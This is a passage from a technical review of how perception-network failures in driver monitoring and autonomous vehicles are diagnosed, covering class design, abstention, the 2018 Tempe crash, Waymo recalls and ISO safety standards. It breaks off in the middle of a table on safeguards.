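When trained only on the new labels, the detector learned to treat cars as background because those labels left cars out. CL3DOD avoids most of this by using the earlier detector's outputs as labels for the old classes. It worked less well on KITTI, where the score for the old classes on the easiest objects fell from 79.04 to 66.21. Training on all the classes together gave 76.52.

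Engineers could easily avoid this problem in the gaze network by relabelling all the simulated images and retraining. The simulator records eyelid opening and pupil position, so a program could assign the labels "closed" and "middle centre". Relabelling only the new images would not be enough, because the original training set would still train the network to assign a direction to a closed eye. The new classes would also create new borderline cases, such as an eyelid opening of 20 pixels or a pupil 11.5 pixels from the centre.

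### Adding an "unknown" output

Engineers can't list every object that might lie on a road. A detector may label an unlisted object as a known class or, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out, ignore it. One remedy is to add a single class for everything else.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector with an "unknown" class without using any real examples of that class. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes, used a second network to check and outline the objects, and labelled them all as unknown. They compared the result with an ordinary detector, counting everything the ordinary detector found as an alarm, whatever class it assigned.

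| Test images | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector: found / false alarms | With "unknown" class: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

With the new class, the detector found 332 more objects on RoadObstacle but also raised 327 more false alarms. On LostAndFound, it found more than twice as many objects as before and raised fewer false alarms, but two of every three alarms were still false. A car that braked for every false alarm would be hard to use and could cause accidents.

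The average score for the known classes also fell, from 40.8 to 38.8, and the score for bicycles fell from 35.8 to 32.3, partly because the researchers painted over some of the real bicycles, which were already rare. Using only a quarter of the artificial objects kept most of the benefit. The score for unknown objects on RoadObstacle was 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set, while the score for the known classes fell by only 0.4 points instead of 1.7.

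False alarms are a problem for LiDAR too. According to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), some earlier methods mark tree trunks in forests as unknown objects. On general images, the detector in *NEST* (2026) found more unknown objects than its competitors, but only 29.8% to 43.5% of them.

A single "unknown" class may also be too broad to act on. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, note that a car should yield to an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris, so they train a detector to assign unknown objects to rough categories. Similarly, an "unknown" output from the gaze network would not distinguish closed eyes from eyes looking straight ahead, although the first suggests a sleeping driver and the second may be normal. Engineers already know about both situations, so separate classes would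 be more useful.

### Letting the network abstain

A network can reject an input instead of learning a new class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection suits borderline cases, and novelty rejection suits training gaps. A standard rule for ambiguity is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a set limit.

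In the worked example for gaze, a network with an angle error of 3 degrees fails on 5.3% of images. Suppose it abstains whenever its estimate lies within 3 degrees of a threshold, which is equivalent to requiring a probability of at least 84%. It then gives no answer for 13.3% of images and avoids 79% of its failures. The failure rate among the remaining answers is 1.3%. However, the network also withholds about two correct answers for every failure it avoids.

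Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what the car does without an answer. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) argues that accepting a "low" reading when the driver's true state is "high" is more dangerous than abstaining and triggering a cautious intervention. But if the interventions come too often, drivers may learn to ignore them.

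*Beyond Confidence* (2025) describes a system for autonomous vehicles that uses one limit to determine when to abstain and another to produce a set of possible classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For an eye close to the threshold between two classes, the set might contain both, which is more informative than no answer. The guarantee fails for a closed eye if the network has no "closed" class, because no set of gaze directions contains the correct answer. Abstention may also fail, since the network can be confident about an image that fits none of its classes.

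### Moving the thresholds or predicting an angle

Moving a threshold can help if engineers put it at an angle where drivers rarely look, or where confusing the two classes does no harm. Widening the classes reduces the failures but makes the output less informative. Engineers could also accept either neighbouring class when the eye's angle is within 3 degrees of a threshold. In the worked example, this would cut the failure rate from 5.3% to 1.1% without changing any outputs, so it is justified only if the car can safely act on either answer.

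A network that predicts an angle has no class thresholds. If the true angle is 66 degrees and the output is 69, the error is 3 degrees, just as it would be in the middle of a class. A single angle for gaze direction would still be unstable when the eye looks straight ahead. Predicting horizontal and vertical angles separately solves this and makes a "middle centre" class unnecessary. Closed eyes would still need a separate output.

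Gaze classes, usually called zones, are still the most common choice in driver monitoring, according to *SGAP-Gaze* (2026). But *TransGaze-Object* (2026) describes a shift towards mapping the driver's gaze directly onto the view of the road, because zones such as "windscreen" don't show which object the driver is looking at.

These continuous methods also have large errors. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) cites an average error of about 187 pixels for one earlier method, on a road view 1,920 pixels wide. That is nearly a tenth of its width, enough to confuse a pedestrian with a parked car.

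Class borders also matter again when the system has to name what the driver is looking at. The method in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) first estimates a point in the road view, then chooses among the objects and regions around it. It identified the correct target for 79.92% of the objects relevant to driving and 85.58% of the cases in which the driver was looking at the road. These results required a separate calibration for each recorded sequence.

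## Accidents, recalls and deployment records

Accident investigations and recalls show which failures lead to harm on the road, and they can reveal situations that no test set contained. They are weaker evidence about why a network failed, because investigators and companies rarely publish its training data or internal features.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

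The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using data recorded by the car. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the system classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). To predict an object's path, it combined the object's previous positions (its tracking history) with a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary.

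Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and had to predict its path as if the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
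| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was crossing the road from left to right, but the system discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her class. When it kept one class long enough to begin a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could.

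Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room if the system had reacted at once. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

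### Definition, perception, design and oversight

The class set contained a correct answer, "pedestrian", but the system never used it.

The incomplete definition was in the next stage, where the system assigned goals. It had no goal such as "crossing the road" for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This gap resembles a missing class. Without such a goal, the system could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

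The perception system failed to classify her correctly, and the cause is unknown. A training gap is plausible if few training examples showed people pushing bicycles across a road at night. She may also have been a borderline case between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", although that would not explain why the system also classified her as "vehicle" and "other". She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so the earlier classifications relied on radar and lidar, which may not have given enough information. Engineers would need the system's class scores and a count of similar training examples to choose between these explanations, but the accident report includes neither.

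Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators had reported encountering such pedestrians, and its training course prepared operators for them. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Engineers therefore did not need a clustering method to discover the situation. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

Several other design decisions removed chances to prevent the death. After detecting an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second to avoid braking hard for a false alarm, and it did not warn the operator during that second. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, the system would slow the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

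Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The human operator also failed to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked recordings to see whether they were paying attention. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have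 had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The probable cause therefore doesn't include classification. Accident investigators look for everything that could have prevented the harm, while engineers who cluster failing images look for what made the network's output wrong, so the two groups can reach different but correct conclusions about the same crash.

#### Testing the changes in simulation

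After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's tracking history when its class changed. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and removed the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018. That version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

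The simulation shows that the new software could handle this situation, but not which change was necessary. Because the new version classified the pedestrian correctly, the old rule about tracking history might no longer have mattered. Uber could have tested each diagnosis by rerunning the simulation with one change at a time, for example by keeping the old classifications and changing only the rule about tracking history.

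### Recalls over unusual objects

In the US, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left it blank or marked it "not reported" in all six of its reports discussed here. Waymo's explanations appear in its descriptions of the defects and remedies.

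#### A pickup towed at an angle

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo explains that its software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move. The company calls such an encounter "exceptionally rare". It updated the software in all 444 affected cars.

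A training gap fits best of the three causes, because the network was probably trained on few or no examples of this arrangement. But Waymo doesn't say whether it added training data. If part of the software was written on the assumption that a towed vehicle follows directly behind the tow truck, the fault was in that assumption. A random error is unlikely, since two cars had collisions in the same situation. A single test of this arrangement could have exposed the problem.

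#### A utility pole in an alley

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur when four conditions held together:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
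- the pole was in the car's intended path; and
- there was no other object near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision would cause. If so, the low score for a solid pole was an error in a numerical output. It could come from a training gap, since poles rarely stand in the drivable part of a road. The missing map edge is a separate fault, unrelated to the network's training.

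Removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented the collision, so several of them could qualify as a root cause under the ISO definition. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in 672 cars, so if the collisions stopped, that would not show which correction was responsible.

#### Gates and chains

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. All 16 took place between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury.

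Waymo attributes the barrier collisions to how the system detected the barriers or responded to them, but does not say how many had each cause. If the system missed a thin chain, it may have learned from too few examples or had no suitable class. If it detected the chain but kept driving, perception may have worked and the planning software may have failed.

According to Waymo, a software update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the recall report includes no collision rates. The update reached the 1,212 affected cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, and it is unclear from the report whether that car already had the new software.

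### School buses

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo gives an unusually specific explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way and direct it to move on. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

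Waymo's explanation does not point to a borderline case, a training gap or an incomplete class definition. The car had recognised that it should stop, but a changed prediction interacted with an older rule and caused the fault. The timing supports this account, because Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new release. Looking for missing images of school buses in the training data would not have found the fault.

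Violations continued after the update. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

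The immediate error here was human. It had the same effect as a label error, except that the wrong answer went straight to a moving car. It also shows a weakness of letting a system abstain, since the person who takes over the decision can get it wrong. The preliminary account doesn't include the reason for the car's request. The signals may have been hard to see from the car's position, as in a borderline case, or the car may always have requested help in such situations.

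In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's recall had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

Waymo's original diagnosis could still be correct. The update may have ended the violations caused by the rule about priority vehicles, while others continued for different reasons. To find out, investigators would have to sort the violations by type and compare how often each type occurred per bus encounter before and after the update.

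### Closed freeway lanes

The 2026 construction-zone recall is more closely related to perception. On two days in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, but it doesn't say which explanation applies to which car. A failure to recognise an unfamiliar arrangement of cones or signs could come from a training gap, whereas misplaced priorities are a design fault.

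Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more help from remote workers. All the affected cars that could drive without a human driver had the new software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

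The June update did not solve the whole problem, since more incidents followed it. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the published figures don't include the number of closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it. The autumn incidents may also have had different causes, since the new recall covers closed freeway lanes in general.

#### Restrictions that remove failures without explaining them

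Keeping the cars off freeways prevents freeway failures whatever the cause. After one of its cars came to a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo similarly kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping.

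That restriction narrows the operational design domain and can make the cars safer immediately, but it doesn't test any explanation of the failure. The car had detected the danger, so none of the three causes clearly fits. The system may have chosen its response badly, or it may have underestimated the depth of the water.

Claims Journal describes another failure, a collision that followed when a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. An image taken while the officer is hidden can't show what the officer wants, and training on more such images would not fix that. A system that stored the earlier signal could still act correctly.

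### What a few published cases can establish

These cases are too few to show how common each cause is, and they include only failures that someone noticed and considered serious enough to report. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in 2025, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Like a cluster, a recall report contains only failures. It doesn't show how often the cars handled the same situation correctly, or how they compare with human drivers. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a list of recalls can't be used to check that figure.

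The cases show that a wrong image classification is often only one part of a dangerous failure. Wrong predictions, badly ordered priorities, missing map information and human mistakes also contributed. A study of only the images on which a single network fails would miss most of these causes.

### Sorting deployment failures automatically

Companies have many more records than they publish, and people can't review all of them by hand. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used language models to sort videos of failures into categories that were not defined in advance, and tested the method on three kinds of data.

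| Failures | Videos | Examples of categories found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doing kitchen tasks | 100 simulated, 30 real | Failed grasps and drops, wrong tool or container, misread scenes | Eight categories defined by experts |
| Driving | 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses | Rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations, poor visibility | A US government list of pre-crash situations |
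| Indoor robot | Simulated collisions in an office building | Thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces, misjudged gaps | Failure types that researchers had found by hand |

The method starts at the moment of failure and works backwards and forwards through the video. It keeps a frame only if its CLIP features differ enough from those of the last frame kept. This removes near-duplicates but preserves the events that led to the failure.

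A vision-language model then describes what happened in each video and proposes a cause. A second model groups these explanations into categories. Because the categories depend on the wording of the instructions, the method repeats the grouping with several versions of the instructions and merges the results. Finally, it assigns each video to the best-fitting categories and marks any video that fits none. These outliers could be the most useful to engineers looking for situations nobody anticipated.

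#### How well the explanations matched expert judgements

The kitchen videos provide the best check because experts had already recorded why each attempt failed. Another language model judged that the proposed explanation agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated videos and 57% of the real robot videos.

The categories did better than the individual explanations. They covered all eight of the experts' categories, with an average precision of 0.92. These scores are not comparable with purity and coverage in the planted-cause experiments, because a language model calculated them by comparing descriptions of the categories, not the videos in them. In a separate test of assigning failures to categories, the method scored 85.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while matching by the similarity of text features scored 32.4%.

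The evidence for driving is weaker. Gupta and colleagues lacked an expert explanation for each video and judged the categories by inspection. The videos came from cars with human drivers, because no public collection of failure logs from autonomous vehicles was available. The categories therefore don't show why a perception network failed. "Rear-end collision", for example, describes an outcome that could follow from a missed car, a misjudged distance or late braking.

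The categories were still useful for predicting danger. The researchers gave them to a vision-language model that analysed driving videos for signs of a coming collision. Its F1 score was 71.4%, compared with 54.1% without the categories. On videos from a different collection, it scored 77.9% with the categories and 69.6% without them. The warnings came an average of 0.61 seconds before the event. A car at 45 mph travels about 12 metres in that time.

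#### Retraining the indoor robot

The indoor robot's categories are closer to root causes because they describe what its camera saw before the robot hit something. Gupta and colleagues used them to choose where to collect 40,000 more training samples, such as places with featureless walls or thin objects. After retraining, the share of test runs that ended in failure fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

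For the robot, untargeted data produced 43% of the improvement that targeted data did. In the HUDD experiments, random selection produced a much larger share for most networks. Choosing the right situations therefore seems to have mattered much more for the robot than for most of those networks, which supports the view that many of its failures came from training gaps.

However, the comparison may favour the targeted data, because the researchers describe an improvement in places where the robot had often failed. If they tested it mostly in those places, the result is weaker evidence of how it performs in the rest of the building. They also don't report how much each category improved. A blank wall may give a single camera too little information to judge distance, so failures at blank walls could remain even if failures involving thin objects disappeared.

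## How a diagnosis enters functional safety analysis

A category such as "thin protruding objects" describes where a robot fails. To decide how to respond, engineers also need to know how often the robot meets such objects and how much harm a collision could do. For road vehicles, they make these judgements under three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards.

### What the three standards cover

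| Standard | Current edition | Scope | Example from a gaze system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | A damaged camera produces noisy images |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards in a system that has no fault but can't handle a situation | The network misreads a fully turned head |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Extra guidance on both kinds of hazard when a system uses AI | Engineers check whether the training set contains enough turned heads |

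ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system depart from it. A neural network can work exactly as built and still give a wrong answer, so most of the failures described so far belong under ISO 21448. Engineers often use "functional safety analysis" for the whole process, however.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the other two standards to AI. It adds a model of how AI errors arise and guidance on analysing datasets and test results, but leaves the vehicle's hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. According to the framework,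 engineers have no such targets for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

All three standards are due to change. ISO lists ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) as awaiting revision, and gave ISO/PAS 8800 the same status in February 2026. In March, a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*) was at the working-draft stage.

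### Triggering conditions and insufficiencies

ISO 21448 distinguishes triggering conditions from functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the weakness in the system that the triggering condition activates. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception.

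In these terms, "bags in child seats" is a triggering condition, although the clustering studies call it a root cause. The corresponding insufficiency might be that the network was trained on too few such images. ISO 21448 uses "potential triggering condition" for a condition whose effect has not yet been established. A cluster alone supports only this weaker term until engineers change the condition and see the failure disappear.

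ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what engineers asked the system to do. For example, a specification might omit an uncommon road sign, leaving the system unable to process it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. The three causes of network failures (borderline cases, training gaps and incomplete class definitions) fit this division only roughly.

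- An incomplete class definition is usually an insufficiency of specification. A closed eye without a class closely resembles the omitted road sign. The fit is poor if the specification included closed eyes and a developer forgot to add the class. The network then departs from its specification, which is closer to a fault under ISO 26262.
- A training gap is usually a performance insufficiency, because the network can't do something that the specification requires. But ISO 21448 also counts the detailed requirements that engineers derive from a specification. If their data requirements never mentioned turned heads, the same gap is an insufficiency of specification.
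- A borderline case fits worst. If the camera can't resolve a gaze angle near a threshold, performance is insufficient. But so is a specification that demands a sharp boundary at 67.5 degrees and doesn't cover what the car should do with an uncertain answer.

#### How much causal evidence do the standards require?

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue that popular explanation methods produce the wrong kind of evidence for a safety analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which leads to an AI error that can spread through the system. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, produces a ranked list of influential features, which does not show a direction from cause to effect.

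The researchers derived 19 criteria from the three standards and a fourth safety guide, then scored six kinds of method by whether their output could in principle meet each criterion. On the criteria for identifying hazards, causal graphs scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3. Clustering was not among the six, but the same objection applies to it, since a shared feature doesn't establish cause and effect.

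Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards more strictly than the wording requires. They acknowledge that they took "causal" to mean evidence about what happens when someone changes a condition, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their experiment also shows that a method can produce the right kind of output and still miss causes. They altered images from 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. The causal graph linked only three of the alterations to changes in the car's planned path, while a simple comparison of clean and altered clips detected an effect for all seven. An engineer who suspects a triggering condition may find it simpler and more reliable to change that condition directly than to fit a causal graph.

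### An order of questions

Before engineers estimate the risk from a cluster, they need to know whether its images represent real failures and what might explain them. Working in the following order keeps them from collecting data for a problem that more data can't solve.

| Question | Evidence | Diagnosis it may support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the image realistic? | Photographs of real drivers, limits of human movement, simulator settings | If not, a simulator artefact |
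| 2. Is the label right? | Fresh labels from people who can't see the original one, or the simulator's record of the true state | If not, a label error |
| 3. Does a correct class exist? | The class definitions, and annotators who can choose "none of these" | If not, an incomplete class definition |
| 4. Is the input near a threshold? | Its distance from the class limit, and failure rates at different distances | If so, a borderline case |
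| 5. Is it rare in the training data? | A count of similar training images, and the failure rate after adding more | If so, a training gap |

The gaze network's cluster of closed eyes, for example, contains realistic images with wrong gaze labels. Nobody can correct these labels until the network has a "closed" class. An engineer who began with the fifth question might find few closed eyes in the training set and collect thousands more, all with meaningless labels.

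Engineers should ask all five questions even after finding one likely cause. Some eyelids in the cluster may be close to the boundary between open and closed, so a new class would turn those images into borderline cases. The training set may also contain few closed eyes in dim light. If engineers record a separate answer to each question for every image, they can assign more than one cause to an image. They can also find images that none of the five causes explains, which may indicate a misleading feature in the training data or a fault in the network's structure.

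Engineers can look for some of these problems before the network fails. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes doing this with HAZOP, a method in which experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. For a gaze dataset, they might ask what would happen if it had no images of closed eyes, fewer images of turned heads, or wrong labels. The method is systematic but slow, and it depends on the experts' judgement.

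### From a cluster to a driving scenario

A cluster contains still images, but a hazard develops over time. ISO 21448 defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, including the actions and events that connect them. To turn the closed-eye cluster into a scenario, engineers have to add how long the eyes stay closed, what the car is doing and how it uses the network's output.

One such scenario involves a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. On a motorway, the driver falls asleep for three seconds. The gaze network outputs "top centre", which the car treats as looking at the road, so it gives no warning.

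ISO uses a similar driver-monitoring camera to explain how several conditions can combine to cause harm. The driver must be inattentive, one condition must make the camera miss the inattention, and another must make the car follow a dangerous path. The second condition is needed because the camera's failure doesn't make the car steer wrongly.

### Estimating exposure

A cluster's size is a poor guide to how often its scenario occurs. The following example uses invented figures for a gaze network without a "closed" class, tested on 100,000 images.

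| Situation | Share of test images | Failure rate | Share of test failures | Share of images on the road | Share of failures on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head fully turned | 10% | 30% | 61% | 1% | 5% |
| Eyes closed | 1% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Everything else | 89% | 1% | 18% | 94% | 15% |

In the test, turned heads cause 3,000 failures and closed eyes cause 1,000. In 100,000 images from the road, the same network would fail on 300 turned heads and 5,000 closed eyes, because the mix of situations is different. To estimate how often each situation would cause a failure on the road, engineers multiply its share of road images by its failure rate. The clusters contain only failures, so to calculate that rate, they also need to count the images in each situation that the network got right.

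Test sets often differ from ordinary driving by design. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) recommend filling them with inputs likely to expose weaknesses. When they did this for a stop-sign classifier and a network that finds railway tracks, the measured performance of both fell. Such a test set is good for discovering triggering conditions but overstates how often they occur. Recordings of ordinary driving are better for estimating exposure, although rare situations may require very many hours of recording.

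#### Images are not episodes

The 5% share for closed eyes is roughly what blinking alone would produce if a driver blinks 15 times a minute for a fifth of a second each time. These failures are frequent but harmless as long as the car ignores very short closures.

Suppose that a driver falls asleep for three seconds once in every 100 hours of driving. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 10.8 million images in those 100 hours. Of these, 540,000 show blinks and only 90 show the driver asleep, or about one closed-eye image in 6,000. Engineers therefore need to count episodes per hour of driving, and to define an episode by its duration as well as its appearance.

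They also need to consider how often the other conditions for harm occur at the same time. Suppose the monitoring system misses 20% of these sleep episodes, and the car makes a dangerous steering error in one of every 10,000 three-second periods. If the events are independent, they coincide once in 5 million hours:

0.01 per hour × 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.0000002 per hour.

But darkness could impair both the camera that watches the driver and the one that watches the road. If at night the system misses half of the sleep episodes and steering errors are ten times as common, the rate rises 25-fold, to once in 200,000 hours of driving. An estimate that multiplies the daytime averages would not include this increase.

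### Judging severity and controllability

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as follows.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
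| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D carries the strictest requirements. When severity, exposure and controllability are all at least 1, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management) and has no ASIL requirements.

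A crash at motorway speed could kill, and a sleeping driver can't correct the steering, so the closed-eye scenario is plausibly S3 and C3. Even at the lowest exposure, its total would be 7. But these levels apply to faults, and a missing class is usually an insufficiency. Under ISO 21448, engineers instead compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour.

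A QM rating doesn't remove the need for that comparison. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the system misclassifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The researchers rated this hazard S2 and C2, but gave it QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. ISO 21448 still required a risk assessment because severity and controllability were both above zero. The researchers assumed the risk was too high in order to demonstrate the next steps, so the example isn't evidence that a real product is dangerous.

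#### A bag in a child seat and a misread gaze

The two failures that Attaoui and colleagues contrast can also differ in severity rating. Mistaking a bag for an unattended child causes a false alarm but hurts nobody, so its severity is S0 however common the bags are. Misreading the driver's gaze may be rarer, but its severity can be as high as S3 if the driver isn't watching the road.

The severity of an error depends on whether the network misses a child or reports one who isn't there. If a blanket covers a child and the network classifies the seat as empty, the car may not warn anyone that a child is inside in the heat, which could be fatal. Engineers should therefore separate missed children from false alarms, even when the images in both cases show a child seat with something in it.

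False alarms can also be immediately dangerous when the output controls the car directly. For example, a car may brake for a stop sign that isn't there and be hit by the vehicle behind it.

### Safeguards outside the network

Retraining or adding a class may remove a failure, but engineers can also keep the failure from causing harm. ISO 21448's categories of such measures include modifying the system, restricting what it does and handing authority back to the driver. The diagnosis affects which measures are likely to work.

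| Cause | Possible safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
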